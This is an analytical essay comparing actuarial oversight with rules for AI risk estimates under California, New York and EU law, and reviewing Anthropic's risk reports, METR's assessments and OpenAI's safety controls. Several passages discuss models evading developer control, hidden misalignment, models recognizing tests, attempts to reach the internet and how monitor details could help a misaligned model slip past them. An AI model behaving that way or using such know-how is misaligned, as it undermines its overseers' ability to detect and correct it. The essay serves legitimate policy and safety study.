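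The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline's *Annual Summary of Activities* (2025) shows a similar pattern for 2024, with 96 requests for guidance, 12 inquiries and one recommendation for discipline. The allegations that year included careless reserve estimates that led to an insurer's insolvency. From 1992 through 2025, the board recommended public discipline 54 times and a private reprimand seven times. That is fewer than two recommendations a year across all actuarial work, in a profession whose main US body has 21,000 members.

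In a recent public case, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended a member for one year from August 12, 2026, over his valuation of a fund that provided medical and life insurance to retired workers. He doubted that he was qualified but went ahead, copying a deficient two-page template left by a retired employee who was not an actuary. He assumed that 50 percent of retirees' spouses would take part, although his own report showed 61 percent, and this lowered the estimated cost. He also treated four months of prescription drug claims as a full year's cost. The Academy found that he had not reviewed the relevant standards, even after someone told him about serious deficiencies in the work.

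A reviewer could establish all of this without waiting for the retirees' medical bills, by finding the 61 percent in the report and counting the months of data. This is encouraging for AI, because a disciplinary body could likewise penalize a badly prepared risk estimate before a catastrophe occurred. It would be much harder to penalize an actuary who had carefully documented the 50 percent and given a plausible reason for it.

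### Good conduct or weak enforcement?

The low number of penalties could mean that most actuaries behave well. They must pass difficult exams, and many ask for advice before they act. In 2025 some asked what to do when managers changed their assumptions or pressed them to sign defective filings. Others asked whether they could sign an opinion when other people had done most of the work. Such advice can prevent violations that would otherwise appear in the disciplinary figures. Morris, who was highly critical of the British profession's institutions, had no reason to doubt that the overwhelming majority of its members were dedicated and skilled.

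The count could also be low because the board rarely hears about bad work. It relies on complaints and other adverse information it receives, and does not routinely inspect actuaries' files. Clients may not recognize a poor estimate, and a colleague who does may be bound by confidentiality. In 2025, 31 requests for guidance concerned the duty to report other actuaries' violations, but none of the inquiries in 2024 or 2025 included an allegation that an actuary had failed to report one. Only three of the 24 inquiries in 2025 included an allegation that the work did not meet a standard of practice.

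The second explanation is more convincing for estimates that take decades to prove wrong. Equitable Life's managers used their method for years, and the board, auditors and regulators failed to stop them. A count of complaints in 1995 would have made the company's actuaries look blameless. Good conduct may explain more for routine work that regulators and other actuaries see every year.

Inspecting files that nobody has complained about would give a better answer. Morris pointed out that a unit of the Financial Reporting Council already did something like this for accountants, choosing audits to inspect and concentrating on those that could do the most damage to the economy. Britain's actuarial profession started a monitoring scheme in 2020 that invites actuaries to submit work on chosen topics. Volunteers are probably more careful than average, so a regulator of AI risk estimates would learn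 more by choosing the files itself.

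## What California, New York and the EU require developers to file

The first laws on severe AI risk, in California, New York and the EU, require developers to report on risk, but none requires a numerical probability or the signature of a qualified person. Insurance regulators can obtain much more, including the full report behind an actuary's opinion. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026.

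### Which harms count in California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

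- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk gives numbers for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material." An actuary's warning about loss reserves similarly gives a dollar amount for the error but describes its likelihood only as "significant." Suppose a developer believes there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is one death every ten years. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that risk is material under SB 53.

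The definition also limits what an estimate covers. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the deaths would probably not count, because a human was overseeing the model. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models. A developer's estimate of "catastrophic risk" could therefore be accurate and still leave out harms most readers would expect it to include.

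### Public reports and confidential summaries

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

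Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which sometimes begins before public release. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 contains no rules on how to make an estimate. A developer could write that it had assessed the risk of internal use and considered it low. No provision expressly requires the developer to add a probability, its assumptions or its data. The office receives only the summary, and the law gives it no express power to demand the full assessment.

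Employees who assess or manage these risks may tell the state attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and the law bars the company from retaliating. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. But unlike an actuary who finds an error in her signed opinion, an employee who thinks an estimate is too low has no duty to report it.

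### False statements made in good faith

Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Suppose a developer announces that the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year, and an attack using the model then kills 80 people. The attack alone would not prove the statement false, since unlikely events sometimes happen. The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on how the developer made the estimate:

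- If its own staff had put the chance at one in 100, the statement was probably misleading, and the company could hardly claim good faith.
- If the staff believed the figure but had ignored test results that contradicted it, they may have acted in good faith, but the statement was probably unreasonable.
- If they had used the best available evidence and checked it carefully, the exception would probably protect the company.

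SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the insurance regulators' rule on errors, which covers wrong facts but not poor assumptions. Under SB 53, a sufficiently poor assumption could make a statement unreasonable. But a court would have no professional standard for judging whether an AI risk estimate was reasonable. In a dispute about an insurer's loss reserves, either side could cite the actuarial standards. A similar standard for AI would be useful in court even if no law required developers to follow it.

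The ban may also discourage developers from giving numbers, because "below one in 10,000" is easier to challenge than "very low", especially if someone finds a different figure in the company's files.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue limit, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

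*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This division of work is sensible, but the law provides much less for verification than for companies' own risk management and disclosure. The report says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

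### New York's law and the department that regulates insurers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text has the same definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception as California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

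New York is somewhat stricter in other ways. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers, handles oversight. From January, the department will receive an unsigned summary of the risk that an AI system used inside a company will cause a catastrophe, while even a small home insurer will file an opinion on its reserves signed by an actuary. The department's insurance staff work on very different risks, but they already know how to question an estimate they cannot reproduce.

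New York's AI oversight office is still small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Since then the office has opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

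To register, a large developer files a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, and it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The first contact, who is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries, is the law's closest equivalent to an Appointed Actuary, but does not have to know anything about risk assessment or vouch for what the company files.

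The office may also share developers' summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### The missing outside assessment in New York

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not have to use any. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, calls this the law's central weakness. A developer that hires "tick-box consultants" complies as fully as one that hires rigorous evaluators.

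Schwab also points out that developers have a perverse incentive to promise little, because they break the law if they fail to follow their own frameworks. Suppose one company promises an outside assessment of every model and skips one, while another promises to "consider" outside assessment and never arranges any. Only the first has broken the law, although it had far more outside scrutiny. California's law has the same problem.

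Companies may still promise more than they have to, because customers, investors and employees read the frameworks. Senator Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028.

Schwab wants the state to accredit independent assessors, who would check whether the company follows its framework, whether its tests of the model's abilities are accurate, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether the framework itself is good enough. Regulators would see the findings. She compares the present arrangement to the US aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing employees certify much of their own work before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

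The comparison supports outside review, but aviation assessors can check a design against detailed safety requirements. Schwab acknowledges that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether an AI framework is adequate. She would make the assessment compulsory first and let the office write the criteria later. This would avoid waiting years for a perfect standard, but the first assessors would have to rely heavily on their own judgment.

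The office might be able to improve the filings without new legislation. It can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to state the main assumptions behind each estimate seems to fit this power. A rule requiring independent assessment would go further, and a developer could argue that the legislature had chosen not to require it.

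### How the EU asks developers to estimate risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must show compliance another way.

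Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the code sets out a sequence of work:

1. **Gather information.** The company looks at sources beyond its own model, such as research literature, incident data and expert opinion.
2. **Evaluate the model.** It tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave.
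3. **Model the risk.** It works out how the model could lead to harm, for example through the steps an attacker would take.
4. **Estimate the risk.** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art.
5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It compares the result with criteria that it has set in advance, allowing a safety margin.

Only the EU regime explicitly asks for both probability and severity. But its code accepts scores, matrices and probability distributions, in words or numbers, so a company may file just "unlikely" and "high impact".

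The company also chooses its own acceptance criteria. It must define measurable risk levels, mainly in terms of the model's capabilities, and justify how it uses them. Two companies that estimate the same probability for the same harm could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing a model and both comply with the code.

### The EU's Model Report and outside evaluators

A signatory sends its work to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It includes the risk estimates, the results of the risk modeling, and the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It also describes the safeguards and how the company tested them.

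For each relevant evaluation, the company must describe the method and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random samples are harder to manipulate than examples the company picks, though five may show little about a test with thousands of questions. The company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

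The EU's requirements are much closer to those for an actuarial report than anything in the American laws. For example, a company might estimate a low risk of cyberattacks because it assumes only approved customers will use the model. If it later opens the model to everyone, the AI Office can compare the change with the assumption in the report and ask for a new estimate.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. They do not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough for the same risk. They may also do without them if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

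The evaluators test the model, which is different from reviewing the estimate. They might confirm that the model answers 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, while nobody outside the company examines how the company got from that score to "unlikely". An actuarial peer reviewer would also examine that step, because it involves most of the judgment.

Under the code, companies should assign responsibility for managing and overseeing systemic risk at every level, including the board, but no named individual has to sign the estimate or take personal responsibility for it.

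### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began only four months ago, so the AI Office has had little time to establish what it will accept as an adequate estimate.

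The European Commission's powers are much greater than those of California and New York. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it. Neither state's law lets officials block a release because they consider the risk too high.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose fines for negligent as well as intentional violations, including giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. But an incorrect forecast is not in itself a violation, as long as the company met its duty to assess and reduce the risk.

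| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the estimate be numerical? | No | No | No, but it must cover probability and severity |
| Must the developer state its assumptions? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, about how people will use the model |
| Must an outsider review the estimate? | No | No | No, but outsiders must usually test the model |
| Must a named person sign? | No | No, but the developer must name contacts | No |
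| What if the estimate is wrong? | Up to $1 million per violation if the statement was misleading and the exception does not apply | The same for a first violation, then up to $3 million | No penalty for the error alone; fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

No US federal statute appears to require developers to file estimates of catastrophic risk. The Carnegie report of November 2026 describes the federal government as still grappling with how to govern advanced AI, and expresses hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. Under both state laws, the state can let developers follow a later federal standard for incident reporting instead of its own rules, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

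Federal consumer protection law may already apply to some safety claims. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These are demands for evidence, and the FTC may conclude that neither company did anything wrong.

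The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. If a developer advertised that its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the figure without waiting for someone to get hurt.

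FTC enforcement against deceptive claims works better for measurable claims about safeguards than for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody agrees on what evidence would be a reasonable basis for such an estimate. It also works poorly for confidential filings, because a summary that only the Office of Emergency Services has read cannot mislead consumers. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, with fines only if the company later violates the order.

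### Acceptable risk and verification in Britain

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the developers' cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in this arrangement, two of which directly concern risk estimates.

Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee argues that the government should decide this, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for its decisions. Britain already does this for nuclear power. Without a similar limit for AI, an official who received a risk estimate of one in 10,000 would have nothing to compare it with. California, New York and the EU also lack such a limit, since all three leave developers to set their own thresholds.

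The committee also found that Britain lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims. The institute has the expertise to check them, but it is not a regulator. If a developer called the risk from a new model low and the institute's tests suggested otherwise, the developer would not have to delay the release or explain the disagreement. By contrast, an insurer that replaces its actuary after a dispute must describe the dispute to the regulator.

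The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI safety on November 30. Byrne writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the prime minister took up many of the report's principles. Burnham also quoted a letter from the institute warning that companies now use AI to build their next models, which is speeding up development. Developers must send California summaries on this kind of internal use, but Britain has no such requirement, and a developer can still decline to show the institute a new model before releasing it.

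## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published risk reports in February and August 2026. It let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, review parts of both. In November, METR said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research by July. METR also estimated that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish most of the evidence it had found most informative.

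### How the August report states risk

The August report is 186 pages long and covers Anthropic's models up to July 15. Its main subjects are misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic gives its main conclusions in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in February. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also called the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence. Its newest models had done so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

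The misalignment rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training suggest it is "somewhat unlikely", and the company thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that its actual training methods produced it.

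To check this step, another expert would need to know how much the four grounds overlap. Suppose she starts from even odds and reads "somewhat unlikely" as 25 percent and "unlikely" as 10 percent. If the grounds are independent, the odds against hidden misalignment are 3 × 3 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If all four reflect the same evidence, together they support only "unlikely", a 10 percent chance of hidden misalignment.

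Anthropic names several assumptions that could fail. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or recognize more often that they are being tested. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find than expected. These warnings are specific enough to be useful, like an actuary's comments on a particular insurer's risks.

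Anthropic issued the report in the company's name. Its responsible scaling officer, the co-founder Sam McCandlish, holds the post closest to an Appointed Actuary's, but no professional body could discipline him for a bad estimate. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is not independent because the assessment concerns its own safety.

### What the August report leaves out

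Cyberattacks are not a main subject of the report, although California and the EU both require developers to address that risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this omission and complained that Anthropic conceded objections without changing its conclusions. He was still grateful for how much the company had revealed, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

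One of the disclosures was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed this earlier, and it raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

Insurance regulators would probably treat an opinion based on such a mistake as an error, because it relied on a fact that was wrong at the time. An outside assessor might have found the gap by checking whether the filters had run on a sample of chats. The assessor would have needed access to Anthropic's records, but not the ability to predict biological attacks.

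### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

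Rapid progress leaves less time to test each model and build safeguards. Anthropic warned investors in October that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Markus Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration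 of 1.97.

The public wording was compatible with both the private estimate and an acceleration of 1.3. A regulator would react very differently to those two figures when the threshold is two, so the central estimate seems material by the actuaries' test. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

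The two organizations had disagreed before. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic let METR publish both criticisms, whereas in insurance the public rarely learns of a disagreement between a company and its actuary.

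### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff also made their own estimate of the acceleration. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

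METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's AI models, mostly for analyzing the data. METR depends on developers for access, much as an outside actuary depends on her client for fees. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse it access for future reviews.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. An acceleration of 1.9 means that if the scores used to rise by 10 points a year, they now rise by 19.

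| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what the index can show.

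The estimated acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for part of that time. If the normal rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points is a 1.6-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could give a different answer from METR's.

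METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause of the increase in the rate of progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, while stressing that this was uncertain. If the rate doubled and this guess is right, AI alone raised it to 1.8 times its old level. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly" in the policy.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much more dramatic estimate, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave the polls little weight, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the results.

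METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted these limits from its opening, which stated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### The redacted evidence

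Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

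Another expert could therefore question the index, try another comparison period or reject the 80 percent guess, but could not tell whether the hidden evidence justified METR's overall judgment of about two. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions had mattered much less in earlier work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to that report were justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text.

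METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text also varied during 2026. Before the release of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) carried out a brief assessment based mainly on information from Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on even less information.

| METR's review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to METR's text | Outcome |
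|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days' use of the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

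The October review was the least redacted, but it also had the least evidence to redact, and its three reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own account. A regulator who judged the reviews by their redactions might still trust it most. The November assessment is harder for outsiders to check but probably better informed.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

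This argument is serious and not only commercial. If rapid AI research is dangerous, a detailed account of how one company achieved it could increase the danger. Anthropic had given a different safety reason for some of its redactions in 2025, which was that the text would directly increase the risk of misuse. Virologists can face a similar problem when they need to show that an experiment is dangerous without publishing its method.

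But the same redaction can also protect a company's lead over its competitors or hide weak evidence, and the public cannot tell which purpose it serves. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gives readers at least one outside opinion on material they cannot see.

The argument is also a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator. Insurance commissioners can obtain an actuary's confidential report, and Florida's reviewers examine hurricane modelers' trade secrets in private. An AI regulator would need very good security, since a stolen copy could be very valuable to a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

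### Observed and expected acceleration

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

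The policy allows either basis. Including expectations makes sense because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling may find that it needed stronger safeguards months earlier.

However, an expected acceleration is much harder for an outsider to check than an observed one. If Anthropic said it had observed a doubling, a reviewer could examine the test scores and the comparison period. To check an expectation, the reviewer would also need the forecast, the date it applies to, and the assumptions about models that do not yet exist.

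She would also need to know what "expect" means. Suppose Anthropic's researchers see a 70 percent chance that progress next year will be 1.5 times the old rate and a 30 percent chance that it will be four times. The average is 2.25 times, which is above the threshold, but the most likely outcome is well below it. Two honest people could disagree about whether the same forecast means the company expects a doubling.

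Anthropic's public position changed from "not yet" in August to "met" in November. An actuary should explain such a change. The reason could be new data, a new forecast, or a decision to give expectations more weight. The policy already covered expectations in July, so a statement in August about current speed was not enough to determine whether the condition was met.

Reviewers can check forecasts of research speed within months, which is an advantage over estimates of catastrophe. If Anthropic gave METR a dated forecast for its next model, METR could compare it with the result and publish the size of the error, even if the model's scores stayed secret. After several models, a regulator would know whether the company's forecasts tended to be too low.

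Unlike the risk report, the November 10 statement is a filing that US law requires a company's top executives and most of its directors to sign, and investors can sue over material misstatements in it. The signers are not experts in AI risk, but they have a strong personal reason to ask questions before they sign.

### OpenAI's November 2026 statement

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a much shorter account of its own precautions. It covers three stages: research, internal use, and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. Before and during internal use, OpenAI tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse.

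OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). For research work, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An engineer with access could test the last claim by giving the order and timing the response. But a fast stop helps only if someone notices the problem. If models tried to reach the internet 50 times a year and the monitors caught 90 percent of the attempts, five a year would go unnoticed, however quickly OpenAI could stop the others. To estimate the remaining risk, an expert would need to know how often such attempts happen and how often the monitors miss them.

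OpenAI has a good reason to keep some of this confidential, because a full description of its monitors could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid them. But a detection rate would reveal much less than the monitors' design and be more useful for judging risk.

OpenAI publishes judgments about what its models can do. In *Path to Astra*, from September, it said that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Another expert with access to the model could test that ability, but the "Critical" label does not give the probability of a successful attack after OpenAI applies its safeguards.

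Anthropic's August report is easier to appraise as a risk estimate than OpenAI's November statement, because it states conclusions and gives an argument for them. OpenAI's statement mostly describes controls. An insurance regulator would also want to know the risk before those controls were applied and how well each one had worked.

Outside assessors may be able to supply some of the missing evidence. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its rules for the assessors cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessors' reports will be most useful to other experts if OpenAI lets them publish how often the monitors failed.

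## Numerical risk thresholds and risk models for AI

A regulator cannot compare Anthropic's "low" or OpenAI's "Critical" with a numerical limit on risk, and developers have mostly not set such limits. Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, have published a method for estimating the harm from AI in dollars or deaths. A regulator could compare these estimates with a limit, but they depend heavily on expert judgment that nobody can fully check.

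### Why developers use capability thresholds

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities but not the harm it will cause. That harm also depends on how many criminals use the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

These thresholds don't account for who can use a model or how its abilities combine. Two models with the same test scores can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to vetted customers. A model might also stay just below two separate thresholds even though the two abilities together would let criminals complete an attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as sources of risk, and test scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

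A capability threshold also gives little guidance on how good the safeguards must be. If a model would add $1 billion a year in damage without safeguards and the limit is $100 million a year, the safeguards must prevent at least 90 percent of the damage. Calculating that percentage requires both an estimate of the damage and a limit on it.

### How twelve developers' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. No company used a combination of probability and severity to state the risk it would accept.

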